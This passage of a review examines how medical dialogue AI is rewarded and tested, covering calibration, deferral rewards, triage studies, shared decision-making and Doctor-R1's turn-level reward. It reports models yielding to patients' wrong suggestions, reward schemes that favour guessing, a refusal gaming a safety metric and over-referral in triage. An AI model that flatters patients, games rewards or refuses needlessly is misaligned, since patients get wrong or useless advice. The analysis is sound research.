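| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
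| The same, with a prompt to analyse its uncertainty | 62.3% | 0.34 | 52.6% | 0.39 |
| The same, with a second model estimating confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Correctness plus squared penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The model trained with the right-or-wrong reward was wrong 37% of the time and had a calibration error of 0.37, the same as if it had given every answer with 100% confidence. Its confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. The squared penalty almost eliminated the calibration error and lowered accuracy by about one point. Asking the model to think about its uncertainty, without changing the reward, barely helped.

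On unfamiliar questions, however, even the best model's confidence was off by 21 percentage points on average. Damani and colleagues also found that the model could give contradictory answers with high confidence when it attempted the same question several times. *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026) tests a reward based on entropy instead of the Brier score. Both experiments used general knowledge questions, and neither involved patients.

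#### Two complications in medicine

Medical cases in training sets are rarely a fair sample of patients. Suppose half of a developer's training cases involve a dangerous disease, and a certain set of symptoms raises its probability to 60%. If only 2% of real patients have the disease, the same symptoms would raise its probability to just 3%. A model perfectly calibrated on the training cases would still estimate 60%. Training on many more dangerous cases, which is one remedy for missed emergencies, causes this error, so a developer who does it has to correct the model's probabilities afterwards.

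A model's confidence in its leading diagnosis also doesn't show what the alternatives are. If a model is 90% sure that a headache is a migraine, the other 10% might be mostly tension headache or mostly meningitis, and the patient should act very differently in each case. The developer could apply the same squared penalty to the model's stated probability of each dangerous alternative, if they chose in advance which ones to ask about.

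### Declining to diagnose

*TrustMed-RL* gives its model another option. Instead of naming a disease, the model can say that the case is beyond its knowledge and leave it to a human doctor. The reward depends on the kind of case:

| Final action | Reward |
|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis | up to 1 |
| Wrong diagnosis after examinations or tests | usually 0 |
| Wrong diagnosis without any | −0.05 |
| Deferring on a case marked as beyond the model's knowledge | 0.15, rising to 0.45 during training |
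| Deferring on any other case | −0.05 |

This still rewards guessing in many cases. Suppose that, late in training, the model has gathered all the evidence, its best guess has a 25% chance of being right, and it estimates a 50% chance that the case is marked as beyond its knowledge. Guessing earns 0.25 on average and deferring earns 0.5 × 0.45 − 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.20, so the model earns more by giving a diagnosis that has a 75% chance of being wrong.

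The marked cases also have complete records, but the models the researchers tried on them, with up to 32 billion parameters and access to medical literature, all failed to find the diagnosis. The instructions tell the policy to defer when the history, tests and literature are "insufficient for a safe diagnosis". If it defers in an ordinary case because it hasn't learned enough about the patient, it loses 0.05, but it would have lost nothing by ordering a test and guessing wrongly. The reward therefore teaches the policy to recognise cases that are too hard for it, which is useful, but doesn't teach it to say that it needs more information.

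These labels also go out of date as the model improves. On test cases that the earlier models had failed to diagnose, the trained policy was right 10% of the time, and for 21% of those cases it found the diagnosis in at least one of three evaluations. When *TrustMed-RL* reports diagnostic accuracy, it scores deferring as 0, the same as a wrong diagnosis, so a model that sensibly declined to diagnose would look worse than one that guessed.

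A larger reward didn't guarantee caution either. In some training cases, the model ordered a scan and received an image of the wrong body part or from the wrong type of scan. It earned a reward of up to 0.9 for noticing the error and handing the case over. The model caught 73% of wrong body parts and 92% of wrong scan types after supervised fine-tuning, but 53% and 82% after reinforcement learning. However, it raised fewer false alarms after reinforcement learning. The comparison is also imperfect because the two versions of the model ordered different scans and so met different errors. *TrustMed-RL* suggests that the training rewarded the model for noticing that something was wrong without teaching it enough about what was wrong.

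### Holding on to doubt

A model may be appropriately uncertain at first and then accept a diagnosis because the patient suggests it. The bus driver might ask whether her tingling could be multiple sclerosis, then diabetes, then a stroke. *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested how 17 models respond to a series of suggestions like these.

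They took multiple-choice medical questions and removed the correct answer. The model first had to choose between a wrong answer and "none of the above". If it chose "none of the above", they suggested the other wrong answers one at a time, and each time the model could keep its answer or switch to the suggested one. The table shows how often four of the models rejected every wrong answer.

| Model | MedQA (US exams) | MedMCQA (Indian exams) | Cases from *JAMA* journals |
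|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 69.5% | 48.8% | 49.0% |
| GPT-4o | 41.0% | 30.0% | 19.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 32.7% | 29.3% | 25.8% |
| Qwen3 32B | 6.1% | 12.1% | 12.8% |

On the last two sets, Qwen3 32B rejected three wrong answers in a row about as often as a coin toss would, which is 12.5% of the time. GPT-5.2 did much better, but it was better at defending a correct diagnosis than at rejecting every suggestion when none was right. When the first choice included the correct answer, it picked that answer and kept to it through every wrong suggestion in 76% of the *JAMA* cases.

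A doctor who ignored every suggestion would be guilty of premature closure, so Guo and colleagues also measured how often models switched when the next suggestion was correct. On the *JAMA* cases, GPT-5.2 switched from "none of the above" to a correct suggestion 93% of the time and to a wrong one 20% of the time. Qwen3 32B switched 47% of the time whether the suggestion was correct or wrong.

Guo and colleagues blame the pressure of the conversation, but that seems to be only part of the problem. If GPT-5.2 accepted the last wrong answer as often as the one before, it must have rejected the first only about 77% of the time, since 0.77 × 0.80 × 0.80 is about 0.49. It would then have made nearly half of its mistakes before anyone pressed it to reconsider.

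The models also had to answer without reasoning first, and models newer than GPT-5.2 have since come out. "None of the above" means that all the suggestions are wrong, while "I can't tell yet" leaves open that one of them is right and the model needs to know more.

### Deciding how soon a patient needs care

Sometimes a patient needs to know how urgent a problem is before anyone knows exactly what it is. In January 2026, Ramaswamy and colleagues tested how well OpenAI's health version of ChatGPT judged urgency, in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. They described 30 medical situations, each with and without findings such as blood tests, and varied the patient's race, gender and other details to get 960 responses. The model had to recommend staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, or going to the emergency department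 at once.

Their best-known result is that ChatGPT Health recommended less urgent care than the patient needed in 52% of emergencies. But this figure comes from only two conditions, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin makes the blood dangerously acidic. It excludes four other emergencies that the researchers tested, which were more obvious.

| Emergency | Responses | Under-triaged |
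|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | 32 | 28 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 32 | 5 |
| Stroke | 32 | 0 |
| Anaphylaxis (a severe allergic reaction) | 32 | 0 |
| Bacterial meningitis | 32 | 0 |
| Aortic dissection (a tear in the main artery) | 32 | 0 |

Over all six, the rate is 33 out of 192, or 17%, which shows how much the headline rate depends on asthma. The 17% isn't a better estimate of how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies, because the researchers chose the mix of conditions.

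In one response to the diabetes case, ChatGPT Health correctly wrote that the pattern best fitted "early or mild diabetic ketoacidosis", but then mistakenly advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. A reward for the correct diagnosis would have given this response full marks. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* reports that the tool often recognised dangerous findings in its explanation but still reassured the patient.

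ChatGPT Health also often recommended more care than patients needed. When patients could safely have stayed at home, it recommended seeing a doctor in 65% of responses, and in 95% when it had only their symptoms and history.

#### How much the test format matters

The prompt required the model to choose a single letter, even if it would normally ask clarifying questions first. According to Pulse Today, OpenAI objected that the study didn't reflect typical use of the product. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* by giving the same cases to six other models in several formats. They couldn't test ChatGPT Health itself because it wasn't available in their region.

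The models under-triaged the asthma and ketoacidosis cases 17% of the time with the original prompt. When the researchers rewrote the cases in a patient's words and let the models answer freely, the rate rose to 50%. When the models had to choose one letter for the same rewritten cases, the rate was 21%.

The free answers were less alarming than the 50% figure makes them seem. For ketoacidosis without test results, the models typically told the patient to check her blood sugar and ketones now, be seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or she couldn't take them. The model judges were told to score only the main recommendation, so they often recorded this as "within 24 to 48 hours". A doctor who reviewed a sample thought such answers were appropriate and safe, and also disagreed that the asthma patient had to go to the emergency department at once. The 50%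 therefore partly reflects how the answers were scored, although this was one doctor's opinion and the advice helps only if the patient can follow it.

Across all 60 cases, about 60% of the free answers made the need for more urgent care depend on something the model didn't know yet, and 37% asked the patient a question. In a real chat the patient could reply, so Fraile Navarro and colleagues want tests in which the model can ask its questions and get scripted answers before anyone scores its advice.

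Neither study shows how often current products misjudge urgency. ChatGPT Health has also changed. Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Brings Improved Health Responses To Free ChatGPT*, reports that OpenAI's free default model had caught up with its best models on the company's own health evaluations by June. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) dates the general launch to US users to July, six months after the test.

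### How patients react to a doctor's doubt

Some doctors fear that they will lose patients' trust if they admit to being unsure, and developers might fear the same for a model. Research with patients suggests that the effect on trust depends on how the doctor expresses the uncertainty.

Gordon, Joos and Byrne (2000), in *Physician expressions of uncertainty during patient encounters*, studied recordings of outpatient visits. Doctors often expressed uncertainty, and their patients were more satisfied when they did. But those doctors also tended to give more information and involve patients more, which could explain the higher satisfaction.

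*Doctors' expressions of uncertainty and patient confidence* (Ogden, Fuks and colleagues, 2002) asked English general practitioners and their patients how various signs of doubt would affect a patient's confidence. Both groups thought that remarks like "Let's see what happens" would damage it more than looking something up in a book or on a computer. One difference is that a doctor who looks something up is visibly trying to resolve the doubt.

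The most direct comparison is an experiment by Bhise, Meyer and colleagues (2018), *Patient perceptions in cases of diagnostic uncertainty*. Parents read about a visit in which a doctor wasn't sure what was wrong with a child. Depending on the version, the doctor said so outright, listed a broad range of possible causes, or named the most likely ones. Parents who read the outright admission trusted the doctor less, thought him less competent and were less inclined to follow his advice.

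So the objection is partly right, since a bare "I don't know" can reduce a patient's trust. But a doctor can express the same doubt by naming the likely causes and saying what to do next. The doctor could tell the bus driver, "This is most likely a squeezed nerve at your wrist. A nerve in your neck can cause the same tingling, so if the splint hasn't helped in six weeks, you should have the nerves tested." She learns more from this than from "I don't know what's causing this", and it is just as honest.

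The parents in the experiment were imagining a visit, though, and real patients with a doctor they know may react differently. Some parents may also have preferred the list of causes because they didn't notice the doubt in it. If so, a model that learned from patients' ratings might learn to hide its doubt so well that patients wouldn't know to come back when the diagnosis was wrong. Trust is useful to patients only if it roughly matches how reliable the advice is. A patient who completely trusts a diagnosis that is only 60% likely to be right may put up with worsening symptoms for too long.

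### Safety-netting

Safety-netting prepares the patient for the possibility that the diagnosis is wrong. Roger Neighbour, a British general practitioner, popularised the idea in his 1987 book *The Inner Consultation*. He gave doctors three questions to ask themselves: what do I expect to happen if I'm right, how will I know if I'm wrong, and what would I do then?

*Diagnostic safety-netting* (Almond, Mant and Thompson, 2009) turned this into advice on what to tell patients. A doctor should tell the patient if the diagnosis is uncertain, and describe the specific symptoms to watch for, how and where to get help, and how long the illness will probably last. The bus driver's model named one symptom, in words she didn't understand, and didn't say where or when to get help. It could have told her to see her doctor promptly, without waiting for the six weeks to end, if she started dropping things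 or the muscle at the base of her thumb looked thinner.

There is little evidence on how much safety-netting improves patients' health, though it makes obvious sense. *Safety netting for primary care* (Jones, Dunn and colleagues, 2019) found that national guidelines widely recommend safety-netting, but that there was no consensus on when to use it or what it should contain. Without a common definition, the results of different studies are hard to combine.

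Serious diagnostic mistakes are also too rare to measure in small trials. In the English study of missed diagnostic opportunities, about 1.6% of consultations involved a possible missed opportunity that led to moderate or severe avoidable harm. If safety-netting prevented a quarter of that harm, a trial would need about 13,500 consultations in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A company with millions of users could run a trial that large if it could find out what happened to those users afterwards.

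Current models already do some safety-netting without special training. The conditional advice in Fraile Navarro and colleagues' study, such as going to the emergency department if ketones are high, tells the patient what to check and where to go. Automatic safeguards can be less dependable. ChatGPT Health can display a crisis message when a user mentions suicidal thoughts. In one scenario tested by Ramaswamy and colleagues, the patient had identified a method of suicide. The message appeared in all 16 conversations without test results and in none of the 16 with them, although the results had no bearing on the danger.

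An outcome reward gives no credit for any of this, but simply rewarding warnings would encourage the model to list every red flag and recommend the emergency department for each. That would frighten people with colds and make it harder for someone with a serious illness to pick out the one warning she needs.

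## Explaining the condition and deciding treatment with the patient

The warnings a patient needs depend partly on her treatment, and a correct diagnosis often leaves more than one reasonable option. The bus driver could wear a splint or have an injection, and her tingling fingers don't show which she would prefer.

### One diagnosis, two treatments

Suppose treatment A brings relief to 80% of patients with a disease but gives 10% a lasting side effect. Treatment B brings relief to 60% and has no side effects. If relief is worth 1 and the side effect costs s, then on average

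- A is worth 0.80 − 0.10 × s.
- B is worth 0.60.

A is better only when s is below 2, meaning the patient would mind the side effect less than twice as much as she would welcome the relief.

The percentages come from trials, and her doctor should know them better than she does, but only she can supply s. In theory, a doctor could ask what risk of the side effect she would accept in return for guaranteed relief. If the highest risk she would accept is 50%, s is 2. In practice, a doctor would more likely ask how she would cope with the side effect.

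Suppose s is 1 for half of the patients and 3 for the other half. Giving everyone A is worth 0.60 on average, and so is giving everyone B. Giving each patient the treatment that suits her is worth 0.65. Asking about the side effect therefore gains 0.05, which is more than the 0.03 that Murphy and Saenz deduct per question. If the reward is for the correct diagnosis, the model gains nothing by asking and still loses the 0.03. Rewarding the model for matching a reference treatment wouldn't solve this, because if the reference were A, the model would get full marks for recommending A to everyone, including the half who would be better off with B.

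Parsons, in *Dr. ChatGPT Is Getting Remarkably Good at Diagnosing Health Problems*, gives a more realistic example. Marcus and Tomás are both 68 and have the same slow-growing prostate cancer. They can have surgery or radiation now, which may cause incontinence and sexual problems, or they can have regular tests and treat the cancer only if it grows. In a study of more than 82,000 men, fewer than 3 in 100 died of the cancer within 15 years with either approach, though it spread about twice as often in those who were monitored. Marcus is otherwise healthy and can't bear to leave a cancer in his body, so he chooses treatment. Tomás has advanced heart failure, which is the greater threat to his life, and he watched radiation wear down a friend. His doctor recommends monitoring. A model could find the heart failure in his medical record, but it would have to ask him to learn about his friend's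 experience.

Patients with several illnesses often face such choices. According to *Are care plans suitable for the management of multiple conditions?*, there is rarely a single correct treatment for them, and they often care less about targets for each disease than about staying active and free of symptoms. If their doctor has other goals, they may stop following the doctor's advice.

Some treatments are wrong, however, and models can be good at avoiding them. *Towards Precision Therapy in Hepatocellular Carcinoma* (2026) tested a liver cancer model, HCC-STAR, on 60 cases. Its first choice matched the reference treatment in 79.2% of them, compared with 63.3% for junior doctors and 66.7% for mid-level ones. Part of its advantage came from consistently applying rules about who is fit for surgery and who can't safely have a given procedure. Parsons cites no direct test for his view that doctors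 are still better at weighing treatments, and this result is some evidence against it. But agreement with a reference doesn't show how a model would advise two patients who have the same tumour but different priorities.

### Misdiagnosed preferences

A doctor who doesn't ask about a patient's priorities has to guess them. In 2012, the American physician Albert Mulley and two colleagues argued that a wrong guess is a kind of misdiagnosis. The doctor has identified the disease correctly but misjudged what the patient wants, so the patient gets a treatment she wouldn't have chosen if she had understood the options. They called this misdiagnosis silent. Doctors may discover that they diagnosed the wrong disease when the patient gets worse, but a patient who never heard about another treatment has no reason to complain about the one she got.

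Most of the studies covered by the reviews in *Quantified patient preferences for lifestyle intervention programs for diabetes prevention* found that doctors' judgements of what patients prefer differed from patients' own preferences. For most conditions, doctors underestimated how much the features of a treatment affected patients' decisions. With drugs for type 2 diabetes, doctors and patients largely agreed on which benefits mattered but ranked them differently.

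Patients also differ in how much medicine they want. Some want optional tests and treatments, while others want only what is necessary. *Discussing the potential consequences of a diagnostic label before routine non-cancer screening* points out that general practitioners need to find out quickly which kind of patient they have. A model that learned the average patient's preference would be wrong about many people of both kinds.

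When a doctor misjudges which treatment a patient wants, the result can look like poor adherence. In *Directional AI Advice* (2026), researchers gave randomly chosen patients access to a chatbot before an outpatient visit. Those patients later reported following their doctors' recommendations less closely than patients without access did. That is bad if the chatbot misled them, but it may be good if it helped them recognise a treatment they didn't want.

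### What sharing the decision achieves

The best evidence on shared decisions comes from trials of decision aids, which are leaflets, videos or programs that help people choose when there is no single correct option. A 2024 Cochrane review by Dawn Stacey and colleagues, summarised in *The Meaning of Screening*, covered 209 randomized trials with more than 107,000 participants. People who used an aid scored 12 points higher on a 100-point knowledge scale and were 1.94 times as likely to judge the risks accurately. If 30 in 100 people judged them accurately without an aid, about 58 would do so with one. People were also more likely to choose in line with their values when the aid helped them work out what mattered to them. The reviewers found no sign that aids increased anxiety or regret.

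A dialogue model could do much of what these aids do. *The International Patient Decision Aid Standards (IPDAS) Collaboration* (Stacey and Volk, 2021) lists what a good decision aid involves, including balanced information, clear probabilities, help with clarifying values and disclosure of conflicts of interest. Unlike a leaflet, which has to cover every option for every reader, a model could ask the bus driver whether she can sleep in a splint and then spend the rest of the conversation on the options that remain.

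There is much less evidence that sharing decisions improves health. *Implementing shared decision-making* reports that in 2015 Shay and Lafata sorted the research into effects on patients' thoughts and feelings, behaviour, and health, and found that researchers had studied health the least. A later review of cancer care by Elston Lafata and colleagues found little sign of a benefit to health.

A measure of health may also be the wrong way to judge whether letting patients choose helps them. In the earlier example, if every patient gets treatment A, 80% find relief and 10% have the side effect. If the patients choose, half take B, so relief falls to 70% and side effects fall to 5%. The average value to patients rises from 0.60 to 0.65, but letting them choose would look harmful in a trial that measured only relief.

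Common measures of shared decision-making don't fully solve this problem. *Developing an AI framework to automatically detect shared decision-making in patient-doctor conversations* (2025) uses two of them. Patients report how unsure they feel about the decision, and trained observers use OPTION12 to score how actively the clinician involved the patient. But a patient could feel sure of a choice she had misunderstood, and a clinician could involve her in every step and still give her the wrong percentages.

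### Choice as a right

Doctors would owe patients a say in their treatment even if sharing decisions did nothing for health. *Data over dialogue* (2025) derives the duty to obtain consent directly from respect for the patient's autonomy, which requires doctors to treat patients as ends in themselves.

UK judges have made this a legal duty. Nadine Montgomery, a small woman with diabetes, gave birth in Scotland in 1999. Diabetic mothers had a 9–10% chance of the baby's shoulders getting stuck during a vaginal birth. Her obstetrician didn't mention this risk, partly because she thought most women who knew about it would ask for a caesarean. The baby's shoulders did get stuck, and he suffered severe disabilities.

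In 2015, the Supreme Court ruled for Montgomery, holding that a doctor must take reasonable care to make the patient aware of any material risks and of reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably consider it significant, or if the doctor should realise that this particular patient would. A doctor therefore has to learn something about the patient to know what to tell her. The judges added that a doctor doesn't fulfil the duty by overwhelming the patient with technical details she can't be expected to grasp.

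The General Medical Council, which regulates UK doctors, has similar guidance on consent. Doctors must try to find out what matters to the patient, then discuss the benefits and harms of the reasonable options, including doing nothing. The model recommended one treatment to the bus driver and mentioned no alternative.

If patients have a right to choose their treatment, a developer can't treat that choice as just another way for the model to score points. A model that hid treatment B from patients and got slightly more of them to accept treatment A might improve average health, but it would wrong each of those patients.

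### When the patient wants the doctor to decide

Many patients would rather not choose. A frightened or exhausted patient may ask, "What would you do?", and a balanced list of pros and cons doesn't answer her. *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning* (2025) describes shared decision-making as a balance between deciding for the patient for her own good and giving her the facts without helping her decide. Rewarding a model for always offering options and never recommending one would train it not to give patients that help.

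Handing over the decision leaves s in the calculation. Tomás's doctor could recommend monitoring because she already knew about his heart and his friend. A model talking to him for the first time could ask one or two questions about what he would find hardest to live with, then recommend something and explain why. He would also need to know roughly what he was agreeing to, because otherwise his consent might not be valid.

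According to *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (2026), language models favour a patient's autonomy when the case presents the decision as the patient's, but her welfare when it presents the decision as the clinician's. A patient who said "you decide" might therefore get the treatment the model rated best for her health, when she only wanted someone else to apply her priorities.

### An explanation the patient can use

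A patient can't take part in a decision or carry it out unless she understands what the doctor tells her. The model could have justified the bus driver's diagnosis by saying, "Nocturnal paraesthesia in the median nerve distribution, relieved by shaking and without neck pain, favours carpal tunnel syndrome over cervical radiculopathy." A neurologist could check that reasoning, and a judge looking for sound medical arguments would probably score it well.

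This explanation would be more useful to her: "A nerve is getting squeezed at your wrist. Bending your wrist in your sleep makes it worse, so wear the splint every night and take it off to drive. Tingling that eases when you shake your hand fits this much better than multiple sclerosis." It gives less of the evidence, but it tells her what to do and addresses her fear, which the model would have had to ask about first. Such explanations are also hard to grade, and the ratings from MAQuE's model judge matched people's ratings less closely on clarity than on empathy.

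#### What patients remember

Patients commonly forget or misunderstand 40–80% of what doctors tell them, according to *Effects of Physicians’ Information Giving on Patient Outcomes* (Lie, Juvet and colleagues, 2021), a review of 17 randomized trials of ways to give information. Eight of the reviewed articles included a total of ten tests of what people remembered or knew, and four of those tests found a significant improvement. The table shows seven of the ten.

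| What the person explaining did | People | Score with it | Score without it | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered the information like a book, from headings to details | 234 | 9.7 of 28 | 8.3 of 28 | Yes |
| Showed diagrams with a consent form | 65 | 7.3 of 12 | 5.5 of 12 | Yes |
| Kept quiet and listened when the patient showed emotion | 137 | 80% | 71% | Yes |
| Responded to the emotion with supportive words | 136 | 78% | 71% | Yes |
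| Announced topics and numbered the points | 148 | 15.7 of 27 | 14.9 of 27 | No |
| Said that the patient's worry was understandable | 148 | 14.6 of 27 | 15.9 of 27 | No |
| Had training in plain language, repeat-back and other techniques | 30 | 41% | 42% | No |

Structure helped most for people with the least medical knowledge, who recalled 42% more items with it. Even so, people who heard the structured version recalled only about a third of the items. The two responses to emotion helped people recognise the right answer from a list, but not recall it unaided. Most participants were students or other volunteers imagining themselves as patients, and they took the tests immediately afterwards, whereas the bus driver has to follow her instructions for six weeks.

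The patient can reread a written chat, which helps if she forgets the plan but not if she misunderstood it.

#### Asking the patient to repeat the plan

Only two of the trials in Lie and colleagues' review asked patients to repeat what they had heard, and both were small. In one, having patients repeat the key points of a consent form took longer than showing them diagrams, and the researchers detected no difference in what the two groups understood. The other trial, in the last row of the table, used repeat-back as one of several techniques. Neither trial shows whether repeat-back alone works better than an ordinary explanation.

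Checking a patient's understanding is also meant to show the doctor what still needs explaining, which a memory test doesn't do. In a text chat, the bus driver might just copy the instruction from the screen, so a better question would be, "You're about to start your shift. Is the splint on or off?"

Training with simulated patients could easily discourage such questions. A language model playing the bus driver responds as if she understands "thenar" unless its designers tell it otherwise. If the simulated patient never misunderstands, checking her understanding never uncovers a mistake, and a penalty for extra turns lowers the score of a model that checks. Designers can build in some confusion, as in *MedPI* (Fajardo, Proniakin and colleagues, 2026), where simulated patients became confused when a model used medical terms without explaining them.

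#### Informing and persuading

Lie and colleagues also looked at whether information changed what patients did. Their abstract reports eight successes in nine trials, but their table shows seven. The difference is a trial in which 38% of patients who had heard about a drug's side effects reported side effects, compared with 37% of those who hadn't heard about them.

Several of the successful trials used persuasion. In a Korean trial of 66 smokers with heart disease, doctors warned some of them, "The next time you feel this pain you will probably die." Six months later, 67% of that group had quit, compared with 30% of the others. In another trial, 25% of obese patients whose doctors offered them a referral to a weight management group lost at least 5% of their weight, compared with 14% of those who only got advice.

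Few people would object to a doctor pressing a heart patient to stop smoking, though the doctor may overstate the danger. Pressing a patient the same way to choose treatment A over treatment B would be wrong, because it would replace the patient's preferences with the doctor's. A reward based on whether patients accept or follow a treatment doesn't distinguish between these cases, and it might teach a model to frighten patients into one option when a calm explanation would have left them free to choose.

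### How models handle patients' choices

Tests suggest that current models usually let patients choose but do little to help them decide. Amelung, Bean and colleagues (2026), in *How sensitive do we want AI to be?*, had two experts rate twelve conversations in which people asked GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+ about an invented medical problem. The models mostly recommended rather than commanded, and they left room for questions. But they rarely involved the user in the decision, and only two of the twelve got a positive rating for respecting and involving the user.

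In one of the better conversations, the model asked about a stomach ache before suggesting a cause. It never checked whether the user understood the likely cause or agreed with it, and the user had to ask whether to see a doctor. In another, a new mother with breathlessness and exhaustion received lists of possible causes, including a heart attack, with little help in judging which applied to her. The models are old and the conversations very few, so these examples illustrate the failures but are weak evidence of how common they are.

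#### Changing the plan

*MedConsultBench* (Qiao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 newer models on whole consultations. After the model proposes a treatment, the simulated patient raises a new problem, such as cost, difficulty getting the drug or a preference for something else. The model succeeds if its revised plan solves the problem without becoming much worse medically. The study compared the models with records of real online consultations in China. All scores in the table run from 0 to 1.

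| Measure | Real consultations | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.1 (high) | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying the main diagnoses | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.45 |
| Treatment plans with no dangerous drug errors | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.68 |
| Suitable answers to follow-up questions | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| Plans successfully adapted to the patient | 0.81 | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.18 |

Gemini 3 Pro diagnosed slightly better than the doctors but adapted its plans far less successfully. That gap may be smaller than it looks, because much of the benchmark is built from real consultations, which could favour the doctors. On a separate measure of eliciting preferences, offering options and discussing trade-offs, Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.70, GPT-5.1 scored 0.66 and Qwen3-32B scored 0.52.

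Of the 19 models, those that diagnosed better almost always adapted plans better too. The two skills therefore don't seem to conflict, though general ability could explain both. The safety measure also has a weakness, because a response can pass it without giving any advice. In a check on 50 cases, a canned refusal passed 95% of the time, while GPT-5.1 passed 91%.

A model also shouldn't adapt to everything a patient says. If she prefers a treatment because she mistakenly thinks it has no side effects, the model should correct her before accepting her choice. *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care* (2026) describes a test for this in which a simulated caregiver states no preference, a preference for the best option or a preference for an inferior one. If the model recommends the inferior option only when the caregiver prefers it, and the caregiver has given no reason that bears on the choice,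 the recommendation is probably sycophantic.

#### Too much to read

Models can also explain too much. In *MedPI*, Fajardo and colleagues ran 7,097 conversations between nine models and 366 simulated patients, and model judges scored the conversations on 105 criteria. OpenAI's models scored highest in every broad area except communication. They and Grok 4 scored 20% or less on conciseness, avoiding repetition and managing their questions. If patients retain only about half of what they hear, an answer that covers everything may leave them with less of the information they need. However, no person checked these scores, and the judges were all Google Gemini models.

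#### Whose values decide

When a model recommends a treatment without asking about s, its recommendation still assumes some value for s. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) tried to infer such hidden priorities from choices. They gave 12 models and 25 US doctors 50 dilemmas, each with two defensible options. One dilemma is whether to protect a psychiatric patient by holding her in hospital against her will.

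For each option, the researchers recorded whether it promoted or violated four values: autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm and justice. They then fitted the equation

log(p / (1 − p)) = w₁Δ₁ + w₂Δ₂ + w₃Δ₃ + w₄Δ₄

where p is how often someone picked the first option, each Δ is how much better that option serves one of the values, and each w is the weight the person or model seems to give that value. Finally, they converted the weights into shares that add up to 100%.

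The doctors as a group gave autonomy a share of 44%. Eight of the twelve models gave it a share within the range of individual doctors, but GPT-5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Sonar Pro gave it only 6% to 13%. Every case stated the wishes of the patient or of someone speaking for her, so these low shares weren't due to missing information.

The exact shares are uncertain. When other doctors reclassified the options, the full ranking of the four values stayed the same for only 2 of the 12 models, though GPT-5.2, Grok 4 and Sonar Pro remained furthest from the doctors. (OpenAI paid for part of the study.)

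The models were also much more consistent than the doctors. In 24 of the 50 cases, no more than 70% of the doctors chose the same option, but in 82% of cases a typical model gave the same answer at least nine times out of ten. A patient who dislikes one doctor's priorities can ask another doctor, but if she asks the same model again, she will probably get the same priorities.

Telling a model what the patient wants helps somewhat. In *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, Basu (2026) gave four models two patients' cases, with and without statements of the patient's preferences, such as valuing quality of life over length of life. The models rated the aggressiveness of their recommended treatment from 1 to 5. With no stated preference, GPT-5.2 averaged 3.5, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro averaged 2.0, so patients who didn't state their wishes would get quite different advice depending on the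 model.

When the patient did state a preference, the ratings moved by an average of 0.5 to 1.1 points. They moved in the expected direction 63% of the time for Gemini 3 Pro and every time for DeepSeek-R1. A small change can be appropriate, since some preferences should hardly affect the treatment of chest pain. Two cases are also too few to rank the models. Telling GPT-5.2 to list the patient's values before answering didn't make it more responsive to them. All four models acknowledged the patient's wishes in every answer, so a judge that checked only for an acknowledgement would have given them all full marks.

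## Rewards that also score the conversation

Developers trained two medical dialogue models, Doctor-R1 and ResidencyRL, with rewards that cover the diagnosis and the conversation. Both models became more accurate and scored higher for communication. But model judges gave most of those scores, and neither reward covers everything a patient needs after the diagnosis.

### Doctor-R1's score for every turn

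Lai and colleagues trained Doctor-R1 from Qwen3-8B, a general-purpose model with 8 billion parameters, on 100,000 simulated consultations of up to ten turns each. The outcome reward was 1 for a correct diagnosis, 0.5 for a partly correct one and 0 for a wrong one. The model also received a process reward after every turn, based on a separate Qwen3-8B model judge that scored the turn from −5 to +5 on eight qualities.

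| Quality | Weight |
|---|---|
| Safety | 1.0 |
| Reasoning | 1.0 |
| Medical accuracy | 1.0 |
| Information gathering | 0.8 |
| Agreement with an expert standard for the case | 0.7 |
| Completeness | 0.7 |
| Empathy and clarity | 0.5 |
| Humility | 0.5 |

The reward for a turn is

R = (w₁S₁ + w₂S₂ + … + w₈S₈) / (5 × 6.2)

where each S is a score, each w is its weight and 6.2 is the sum of the weights. A turn with top marks for everything earns 1. An extra point for empathy and clarity adds 0.5/31, or about 0.016, which is half as much as an extra point for medical accuracy. Humility here is the judge's impression of whether the model sounded too certain. Unlike the squared penalty that Damani and colleagues used, it doesn't depend on how often the model turns out to be right.

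The formula applies only if the turn passes a safety check. A negative score for safety sets the reward to −1, whatever the other scores are, and a negative score for reasoning or accuracy sets it to −0.75. Lai and colleagues call this a veto. In one of their examples, a patient who had had bronchitis for a month mentioned over-the-counter medicines without naming them. The model asked whether a humidifier had helped, when it should have asked which medicines he was taking. The judge gave the question −2 for safety but positive scores for everything else, including 4 for accuracy. Without the veto, the weighted sum would have given this turn a reward of about +0.33, and training could have reinforced the mistake.

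Vetoing a turn for what it leaves out can penalize useful questions, because the model can't ask everything in the early turns. A strict judge might veto a turn spent on the bus driver's fears if the model hasn't yet asked whether her grip has weakened.

#### What the extra scores added

To find out what the process reward contributed, Lai and colleagues also trained a version without it. They tested both versions on MAQuE, the benchmark of simulated patients, and on 500 English cases from HealthBench. HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, uses a model judge to grade answers to health questions against detailed criteria. All scores in the table are out of 100.

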